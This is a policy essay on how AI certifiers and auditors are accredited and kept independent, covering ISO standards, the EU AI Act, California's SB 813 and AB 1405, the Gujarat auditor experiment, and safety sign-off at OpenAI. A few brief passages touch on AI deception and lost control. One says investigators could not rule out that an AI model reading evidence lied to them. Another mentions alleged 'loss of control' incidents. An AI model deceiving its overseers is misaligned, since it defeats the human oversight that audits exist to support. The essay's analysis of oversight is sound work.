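An accreditation body first reads the certifier's procedures, staff records and sample reports, and checks who may sign a certificate. The accreditor's assessors then visit the office, interview staff and trace a few finished cases from the client's application to the final decision. They also watch the certifier's team assess a real client, which accreditors call witnessing. This can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the documents, even when the written procedures are excellent. For example, the certifier's assessor might write down a client's claim that its face recognition system is 99.5% accurate without asking whose faces were in the test.

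After accrediting a certifier, the accreditation body returns for surveillance visits. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, limits an accreditation cycle to five years and normally requires a visit at least every two years. An assessor who was up to date at one visit could have missed several generations of AI models by the next, so the accreditation body may need to return sooner.

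Witnessing will be difficult at frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff, with secure arrangements for the most sensitive material. A developer that hesitates to give Bexley this access will hesitate even more if Bexley brings two observers from an accreditation body. A new certifier may also struggle to find a client for a witnessed assessment, because its assessments have no legal value yet.

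Which abilities an accreditation covers depends on the standard behind it:

- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Among other things, the person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. If Bexley does its own testing, it must also meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its work. Their auditors check a client in two stages, return every year and renew the certificate every three years.
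- ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

An auditor accredited under 42006 could correctly find that Fenwick assigns responsibility for risks, trains its staff and reviews its incidents. Fenwick's model might still explain how to make a pathogen. A buyer can tell from the accreditation that the auditor is able to examine Fenwick's management, but not whether it could have found the problem with the model. Under the Act's procedure for biometric systems, the notified body reviews both the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation.

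### Who accredits the accreditor

Accreditation bodies, which check certifiers, are themselves checked by other accreditation bodies. EU legislation from 2008 gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with certifiers. An association, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), organises peer evaluations, in which a team from other countries inspects a national body against ISO/IEC 17011. The team reads files and watches the body's assessors at work, and the evaluation is repeated roughly every four years. Authorities in the other member states must accept the certificates of a body that has passed. International associations evaluate EA in much the same way.

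The chain therefore ends with the accreditors, who evaluate one another, and the governments that gave them their role. Nobody above them has a better test of competence. Member states must monitor their own accreditation bodies, and the Commission recognised EA under the same 2008 law.

Peer evaluators are good at catching a body that is worse than the others. If the Danish body skips witnessed assessments, for example, evaluators from Spain and Poland will notice, because they know how long these take and what the records look like. They are much less likely to catch a weakness that all the bodies share. If none of the bodies employs anyone who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one, each may report that the others have done everything the standard requires. Peer evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, because the body they evaluate this year may be evaluating theirs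 the next. Governments could reduce both problems by adding outside AI researchers to the evaluation teams.

### How many bodies have qualified

By October 2026, the EU seems to have designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, and possibly none. The trade publication Biometric Update surveyed the competitors in the market in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* and named no firm with a designation. The definitive count is in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies.

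BSI, Britain's national standards body and a large international certifier, was still working toward designation when it launched its AI services on 14 October. Its scheme for high-risk biometric systems follows the Act's procedure but is a pilot. Until BSI becomes a notified body, its assessment can help a developer prepare but cannot serve as the formal certification. The pilot is a sensible way for BSI to prepare for designation, since it produces finished files and lets an examiner watch real assessments.

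DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess the same three kinds of system: remote biometric identification, certain biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. By October, it had not announced a designation.

Certifiers can sell many other AI services without waiting for an authority's approval. BSI has launched a performance test for applications built on language models, and a risk-management assessment that leads to a certificate and BSI's "Mark of Trust". Biometric Update warns that such services are not interchangeable with the assessment the Act requires. A buyer who sees the same certifier's name on both could easily miss the difference.

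Qualified certifiers are scarce in America as well. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the Illinois law requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist". METR and others already examine frontier models, so this is too strong if it means that nobody can do any of the work. It is closer to the truth if it means that there is no profession with common qualifications, enough members and a way to expel bad ones.

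Checking competence makes the shortage of experts worse at first. Bexley, the accreditation body that examines it, and the public authority that reviews the result each need someone who can judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge. They may all be hiring from the same small group of people, and Fenwick can usually pay more. Governments could share examiners across countries or borrow researchers from universities for a few weeks a year. They could also relax the requirements to get more certifiers quickly, but that wouldn't increase the number of people who can do the job.

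### California's application and its registry

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the AB 1405 registry and begin registering auditors, which settles which of Mondaq's two dates for the registry is right. The May deadline applies to the requirements and criteria for IVOs. The order does not set a date for the first IVO designation. It also does not change the 2029 ban on unregistered audits, so the registry could be open for 13 months while registration is still optional.

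To become an IVO, Bexley will have to submit its qualifications, information addressing the agency's criteria, and documents the agency can use to check its claims. It must also list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The statute, as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The statute does not require accreditation, a visit or a witnessed assessment. The agency could add these when it writes its procedures, and SB 813 directs it to follow existing audit standards where practicable.

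Because applicants propose their own methods, the agency has a harder job than an authority with a settled test. If Bexley proposes its test of 200 attempts with a 1% limit, an official can easily confirm that it can send 200 requests, but someone also has to judge whether the questions resemble a real attacker's and who should decide whether an answer is usable. In September, Newsom went further and asked for advice on having developers' safety reports verified under standards that an IVO had found adequate, which would let an IVO choose the standards as well as apply them.

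The agency must convene working groups on its standards and criteria, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know better than almost anyone how models fail, but they would also be helping to decide who is qualified to audit their employers. The agency should therefore publish their suggestions and say which ones it accepted.

AB 1405 registration is much lighter. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor provides:

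- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about accuracy or reliability

Nobody interviews the auditor or gives it a model to test. The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure, and it must report important changes within 90 days. The agency's annual fee covers no more than its reasonable costs.

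The law requires competence but enforces this later. The people whom an auditor assigns to a job must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, and the agency may investigate if someone reports a violation. This keeps entry costs low for small firms and new research groups, but the first evidence of incompetence may be a bad audit, and the client who paid for it might be happy with the result. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its competence and independence rules if they follow their own professional standards. Those standards forbid them to take on work they cannot do, but passing an accountancy exam does not show that someone can test whether a model resists misuse.

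### Accreditation in tiers

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialties. They suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia to cover gaps in their expertise, rather than expecting every auditor to master the whole field. For example, Bexley might earn a general certification with an endorsement for cybersecurity, and bring in another firm for biology. Clients could then see which parts of a model Bexley was qualified to examine.

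The paper's four levels of assurance would work well as the tiers. They range from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so nobody could demonstrate competence at them today. An accreditation programme should leave those tiers empty until someone can, even if a firm offers to be the first.

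The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of how good audits and auditors are. Unlike an entry examination, these studies could catch, for example, a firm that hired excellent people for its application and then gave the work to someone else.

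The difficulty is starting the accreditation programme. The paper assigns this job to the "AI evaluation ecosystem", which includes the organisations that would apply for accreditation. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. It would be foolish to exclude the people who know most from the early work, but they should not set the standards their own employers must meet. A public body should review the standards while they are still easy to change, before the first certificates are issued.

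### Can anyone accredit competence without agreed tests?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 partly because, it argued, AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Its representative told lawmakers that this made the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings.

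This is a serious objection to much of the above. An accreditor can confirm that Bexley's staff followed Bexley's procedure for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens. But if nobody knows which procedure gives the right answer, the accreditor may have confirmed only that Bexley guesses consistently. The certificate would then do some harm, because a hospital or minister would trust the guess more.

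One option is to approve certifiers only for narrow tasks, which the EU's list of codes makes possible. Measuring how often a system mistakes one face for another is a fairly mature skill, and NIST has compared face recognition systems for many years. An accreditor can check whether a certifier has this skill without waiting for scientists to agree on how to test a frontier model for deception. But narrow tasks are not always well understood. DEKRA's accreditation includes emotion recognition, and the AI Act's recitals express serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions. A certifier can competently check such a system's documents and data without being able to establish that facial expressions show what people feel.

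An authority could also approve certifiers provisionally. It might let Bexley certify a few systems in its first year, have public specialists repeat some of Bexley's tests, and end the approval automatically unless the repeated tests confirmed Bexley's results. This would give the authority evidence from real work, which it cannot get from an application. Provisional approvals could become permanent out of habit, especially if developers are waiting and there is no other certifier, so the authority should decide in advance what Bexley has to show by the end of the year.

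In a proficiency trial, the organisers plant known flaws in a system, give it to several certifiers, and compare what each one finds. The trial needs enough flaws to distinguish good certifiers from mediocre ones. Suppose a good certifier finds 90% of such flaws and a mediocre one finds 70%. If the organisers plant five flaws and require certifiers to find four, the good one has about a 92% chance of passing and the mediocre one about 53%. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 17, their chances are about 87% and 11%. Twenty flaws are expensive to design, and the organisers need fresh ones for each trial because certifiers will tell each other about the old ones.

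Trials can only include flaws that somebody already knows how to plant. They could show that Bexley finds hidden instructions in a model or notices contaminated test data, but not that it would detect a dangerous ability nobody has thought of. Trials could still show the authority that it should not yet approve anyone for a task, for example if five respected certifiers examine the same model and reach five different conclusions.

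The objection therefore holds for a general approval to certify "frontier AI safety", which no examiner could justify today, but not for tasks where certifiers can show that they find known problems and get similar results to one another.

### Signs that the check is too weak

An approval based only on paperwork is the clearest warning sign. A consultant can write good procedures for Bexley in a month, and several applicants may buy the same set. If the examiners have never watched Bexley assess a system or tested it on one with known flaws, they have checked only its documents. Public records should therefore state how an authority examined each applicant, as well as whether the applicant passed.

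A scope wider than the skills a certifier has shown is just as worrying. Suppose Bexley demonstrated its work on two face recognition systems and received approval for all biometric systems, including emotion recognition. Or suppose it passed an examination in auditing management systems and now advertises tests of dangerous capabilities. The certificate may look normal in either case, so a buyer would have to compare the scope with the evidence behind it.

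The authority should also compare staff lists across applications, because three certifiers may each list the same virologist as permanently available. Comparing names takes minutes and finds overlaps that would be missed if each application were read separately. If a certifier subcontracts nearly all its technical testing, the authority should ask who did the work. It should also visit again when the specialists who impressed the examiners leave.

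An authority should also look at its own record. If it has approved 30 applicants without refusing one or narrowing the scope of any approval, the applicants may all have been well prepared, or its checks may be too lenient. It could find out by sending a few of them a flawed system under the name of an ordinary client and seeing whether they catch the flaws.

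## Keeping the certifier independent of the company it judges

A certifier that finds a dangerous flaw may keep quiet if the developer can punish it for speaking. How far the developer can do so depends on who chooses the certifier, who pays it, who controls its access to the model, and who may publish what it finds. In frontier AI, the developer usually has most of the say in all four. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically show outsiders non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

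### Why a lenient finding can pay

METR's Rif Saurous told California senators about a "soft pressure" on auditors, which CalMatters reports comes from their wish to keep working with the companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, quotes other evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

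An auditor can expect to lose more money by failing a client's model than by wrongly passing it. Suppose Bexley makes a profit of $1 million a year from auditing Fenwick and expects to keep the work for four more years. Its tests show that Fenwick's new model should fail. If Bexley reports this, there is a 40% chance that Fenwick will hire another auditor next year, so Bexley's expected loss is 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million. If Bexley passes the model, there is a 5% chance that an accident or a leak will expose the mistake and cost Bexley $10 million in damages and lost business, so its expected loss is $500,000.

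The table shows how the balance changes if outsiders repeat the tests in a fifth of audits and catch four out of five lenient findings, or if a public agency assigns Bexley to Fenwick for a fixed term. I assume Fenwick would still have a 5% chance of persuading the agency to replace Bexley.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest, harsh finding | Expected penalty for a lenient one | What pays |
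|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick chooses, and nobody repeats the tests | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | Leniency, by $1.1 million |
| Fenwick chooses, and outsiders repeat some tests | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | Honesty, by $0.4 million |
| An agency assigns, and nobody repeats the tests | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | Honesty, by $0.3 million |
| An agency assigns, and outsiders repeat some tests | $0.2 million | $2.0 million | Honesty, by $1.8 million |

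Repeated tests look less adequate on their own after two changes to the example. First, if Bexley also audits two of Fenwick's rivals on similar terms, and each has a 10% chance of dropping an auditor with a reputation for harshness, the expected loss in the first two rows rises to $2.4 million, which makes leniency profitable even with the repeated tests. Second, if Bexley and its insurer can pay only $6 million between them, a $100 million fine deters Bexley no more than a $6 million one, so raising the chance of catching a lenient finding is more useful than raising the fine.

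Few assessors would do this sum, and fewer would knowingly pass a dangerous model, so the pressure is more likely to affect close calls. Under Bexley's limit of 1%, a model passes with two usable answers in 200 attempts and fails with three. If the third answer is ambiguous, an assessor can call it unusable without lying, which lets the model pass and Bexley keep its client.

### What California's laws forbid

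SB 813 lets an IVO accept money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates. According to the text GovBuddy reproduces, the IVO may not accept terms that make a payment or its size depend on the results. Fenwick therefore cannot offer Bexley $3 million for a pass and $2 million for a fail. But it can pay $3 million either way and decide next year whether to hire Bexley again, which is the threat in the example above. An IVO must also be independent of the company in its operations and management, and must report each year any funding changes that bear on its independence.

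AB 1405 has more detailed rules, which apply to registered auditors when they conduct audits covered by that law. In the text published by CalMatters:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship by itself.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work. If Bexley designed Fenwick's system for reporting incidents, someone else has to audit that system.
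- The individuals who carry out an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or material participation in it.

These rules deal well with conflicts that exist when the audit begins, but less well with the prospect of a later job at the audited company. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law does not, so Bexley's lead assessor could sign a favourable report on Fenwick and apply for a job there days later. The 12-month rule for the company's former employees also expires quickly. An engineer who left Fenwick 13 months ago could help audit a process she built there, unless the general ban on impaired independence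 applies. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The Government Operations Agency could restore the one dropped from the bill without new legislation, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards on independence.

Neither law changes who chooses or pays the auditor. The EU's AI Act also lets a provider choose its notified body, but the provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another one, which makes it harder to try several certifiers and keep the best result. If three auditors each have an independent 50% chance of passing a borderline model, Fenwick has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass by hiring all three.

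### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different arrangements make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a High Court order had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

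The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

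The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
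- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Unlike the payments that SB 813 forbids, the accuracy bonus rewarded auditors when their results matched a second measurement, whether the plant passed or failed.

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that had kept the old rules. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, while the repeat readings put only 19% there. Many auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously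 good. Across all pollutants, they wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The drop was 19 points after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that failed to file reports. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them. The result therefore reflects a change in the same firms' incentives rather than better firms choosing the new work.

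Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so plants just over the limit risked little from an honest report.

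The average reduction is partly due to a few plants that were extremely dirty under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons for thinking those readings were real. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them were responsible for the result. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction. They also argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, since an unmonitored auditor could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

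### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

The finding about incentives should carry over to AI. Bexley's assessors are no more honest by nature than Gujarat's engineers, and they too would depend on a client that dislikes bad news. The experiment also casts doubt on rules that leave the client in charge. Gujarat limited how long a firm could serve a plant, and auditors risked being struck off, but they still reported false readings on a large scale.

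The warning signs should carry over as well. If Bexley charges less than its promised tests cost to run, somebody should ask which tests it is skipping. A regulator could also collect the numerical results from every audit and look for a cluster just inside the limits. Five developers would produce few audits, but each audit could include hundreds of separate measurements.

Random assignment will be much weaker in a small market. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms working in each year of the study. But if three firms can test frontier models and one of them has a conflict, the draw is between two, and Fenwick may prefer one of them. Learning how a developer works is also expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors face such start-up costs, as they do in financial audit. But the auditor may become friendlier with the client the longer an assignment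 lasts, so a fixed term of perhaps three years seems a reasonable compromise.

Back-checks need to change too, and it would be better to repeat a random selection of tests in every audit than to check a random selection of audits. If Bexley does three audits a year and outsiders check 20% of audits at random, there is a 51% chance that they check none of Bexley's work that year. Repeating tests is easier to do in AI, because a developer can save the exact version of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's smoke is different a week later. The colleges that did the checks in Gujarat were not allowed to audit the same class of plants, so they were not competing for that work. In AI, the people best able to repeat Bexley's tests may work for its rivals, which is a good reason for a government institute to do it.

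Reputation might do more to keep auditors honest in AI than it did in Gujarat, because buyers in a concentrated market know the few firms by name and can reward the honest ones. The researchers doubt that this is enough, because concentrated markets in the United States did not keep reporting reliable without oversight. The fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen supports their view.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. In Gujarat, an audit that showed a plant breaking the rules could lead to a fine or closure, and the regulator often imposed penalties when its own inspections found violations. If no official can act on Bexley's finding, an honest report may not change Fenwick's behaviour. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, yet each year around 30% of the plants in the study filed no report. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to stay out, as the least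 safe developers would under a voluntary scheme.

An AI regulator could still run experiments, for example by randomly choosing which audits get a second team. It should be involved from the beginning. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the regulator's formal role among the reasons the Gujarat findings were useful to policymakers. That role included approving the reforms under study and joining the research team.

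### Who should choose and who should pay

If Fenwick chooses its own auditor, it can look for the most lenient firm. A rule that Fenwick cannot dismiss its auditor, Bexley, for three years would reduce the pressure on Bexley to be lenient, but that pressure would return as the contract came up for renewal. Letting an insurer or a large customer choose the auditor would help only if that party would lose money from an accident. A customer that wants the model quickly may prefer a lenient auditor as much as Fenwick does.

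California's expert panel has suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Fenwick could then no longer choose its own auditor, but auditors might lobby the agency for the best jobs, and a governor's office might want a friendly firm for a large local employer. Drawing at random from firms that have the right skills and no conflict of interest would limit both kinds of influence, though the agency would still have to decide which firms qualify.

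Having the state assign auditors would cost money. According to an August 2025 Senate committee analysis in CalMatters' bill database, the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That version covered registration and complaints for all AI auditors, but not assigning them to audits. If the state spent the same amount on assigning 20 frontier audits a year, administration would cost $250,000 to $500,000 per audit, not including the testing itself. Assignment could also cause delays, since the firm drawn may be busy when Fenwick wants to release its model.

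The agency would also need to set fees, because an assigned auditor could otherwise charge whatever it liked. A fee below the cost of the work would repeat Gujarat's mistake. The panel's proposed surcharge on auditors' fees, which would fund public computing, would make thorough audits more expensive than superficial ones, so a levy based on a developer's revenue would be better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and support the auditing market with fees from developers that opted in. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote it, compares the present arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed her idea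 of pooling money to pay evaluators.

Pooling would stop Fenwick from rewarding Bexley directly. But because the fee would be opt-in, a developer with something to hide could stay out, and the clearinghouse would depend on those that joined. If Fenwick supplied $15 million of a $50 million budget, the clearinghouse's director would worry about its leaving much as Bexley's partners worry about losing a client. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it would need an act of Congress, and the developers would probably fight it.

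The other danger is political influence. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, eroded the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It also wants the government to oversee those auditors directly. An administration that could influence the agencies might also influence the clearinghouse, and so decide who investigates a company it likes or dislikes. Publishing the rules for the draw and recording every exception would make this harder to hide.

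On balance, I would start by having the state assign auditors to the few largest developers, funded by a compulsory levy, and let all other developers choose their own under AB 1405. An agency could manage that small number of audits, and these are the companies whose business a certifier can least afford to lose.

### Access to the model

Even with a guaranteed fee, Bexley can do little if Fenwick controls what Bexley sees. Fenwick could provide the model only three days before release, limit the number of questions, or withhold the version without safeguards. It could also cooperate less next year if it disliked this year's report. METR says it works with developers on both evaluations and incident investigations, so the companies it may need to criticise also supply much of what it needs.

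In its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, METR depended on OpenAI even for the model that read the evidence. The $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, which took six days instead of the planned two. According to The Next Web, the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, because it was related to one used in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to do the reading. There is no sign that the free credits softened the findings, but readers have to take that on trust. SB 813's ban would not apply to a gift that came with no conditions about the result.

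It would help to separate access to the model under investigation from the tools used to study it. Fenwick has to provide access, just as a factory has to let an inspector near its chimney, and providing it for free is not a favour. Bexley could pay for the tools from its fee or a public fund, and use another company's model. This would have added $400,000 to METR's costs, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a levy on the whole industry.

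Access can rest on the developer's goodwill, a contract or the law. Goodwill is the quickest to arrange and the easiest to withdraw. A contract can list what Bexley will see and when, but Bexley has to negotiate that list with Fenwick. AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe any material gaps in access, so readers learn of them, but it gives the auditor no right to see anything. In Europe, the AI Act's scientific panel was set up in June with 60 independent experts, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts therefore don't need the developer's permission to start an inquiry, but somebody still has to pay for any large computing job.

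In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as the developers' own safety staff. If Fenwick punished one group for a harsh report, the others could still see the model. Each additional group increases the security risk, however, because it adds people who could leak the model or have their laptops stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

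Companies may also be less candid with assessors who have a legal right of access than with those they invite. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when the law compels an assessment, companies tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win the support they need for deeper changes. Despite this drawback, the law should guarantee a minimum level of access, because Fenwick can withdraw an invitation just when the findings become serious. Fenwick can still offer more access than the law requires.

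### The right to publish

If Fenwick can veto publication, it can commission an audit and withhold an unfavorable report. AB 1405 would allow this, because it requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require anyone to publish it. Fenwick could still advertise that independent experts had audited its model. This would be a good example of the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

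Giving Bexley complete freedom also has risks. Its report might include the prompts that produced instructions for a pathogen, or details that would help a rival copy the model. If Fenwick feared this, it would show Bexley less. An auditor that wanted attention could also exaggerate a minor flaw, and a correction would reach few of the people who had read the original report.

In their letter, the researchers ask for evaluators to have full editorial control. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured way to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. They would allow a redacted version for the public, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Sending the full report to a regulator matters most when the worst finding is too dangerous to publish.

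The terms of Fenwick's review determine whether Fenwick or its certifier, Bexley, controls what is published. Fenwick might take four months to check the facts, by which time the model would be old and few readers would still care. A contract or regulation could limit the review to 14 days, after which Bexley may publish. Each redaction should be visibly marked and explained, and a third person should settle disputes about redactions. Fenwick should never be able to redact Bexley's conclusion, including a finding that a model failed.

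Outsiders also have to know that an audit took place. If developers had to list each audit publicly before it began, a missing report would be obvious, and a developer could not hire three auditors and mention only the one that passed its model.

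## Giving and removing sign-off power inside an AI company

Developers themselves still sign off on most decisions to train or release a frontier model. Suppose a developer called Fenwick appoints a chief safety officer and announces that no model may go on sale without her signature. Her sign-off is binding under the company's rules, but Fenwick can change those rules. Unlike the Boeing engineers who approve aircraft work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, she signs only for her employer. Her power therefore depends on which document grants it and on who can rewrite that document or replace her.

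### Four ways to create the power

Fenwick could write the officer's veto into its charter, the founding document that a company files with the state. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, the board must normally propose any change to the charter, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. The charter can require a larger majority. These requirements would slow a chief executive who wanted to remove the veto, unless he controlled enough shares.

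A board resolution is much quicker. The directors vote that no release may go ahead without the officer's approval, and the veto takes effect the same day. They can cancel it by the same majority at their next meeting, and the public might never hear of either vote.

A published safety framework at least lets outsiders see the rule. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework also sets out how the company can change it. Executive leadership and senior safety, security and legal officers may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Important changes go to a board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their consent. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the public might not learn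 of a looser rule until a month after it took effect. California's SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from rewriting the framework it has to follow.

An agreement with a regulator is the hardest of the four to undo, because Fenwick cannot lawfully drop it alone. It can still weaken if the regulator agrees to loosen the terms or a new official loses interest in enforcing them.

Fenwick could also weaken the officer's authority without changing any documents, by moving her testers to another department or sending her the test results only two days before launch. Fenwick would still need her signature, but she would know too little to justify withholding it.

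### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks the company considers most severe: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff test each new frontier model and send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also examines the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

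OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive (Sam Altman) or someone he designates. The group does make the final decision on whether the framework applies to a borderline model. It must also record its reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, which makes it harder for an executive to overrule the group quietly.

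The board can intervene through its Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee was announced in May 2024 and its job is to oversee major releases. Altman was a member at first but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's power now rests partly on commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general could have sued to block the change because they supervise charities and OpenAI's nonprofit parent had valuable assets at stake. Under the terms Delaware announced, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the release is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit,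 now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security decisions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter is not one of the company's directors but may attend its board meetings.

The company's board can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation's board can replace the company's board. In practice the two boards are less separate than they sound, because nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both when the arrangement began.

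OpenAI cannot release itself from the undertakings, but they protect the committee only if an attorney general is willing to act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems willing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta, who negotiated the state's undertakings, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested those claims yet.

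OpenAI has reorganised the staff who supply the evidence. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The safety department now reports to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company says the team still exists.

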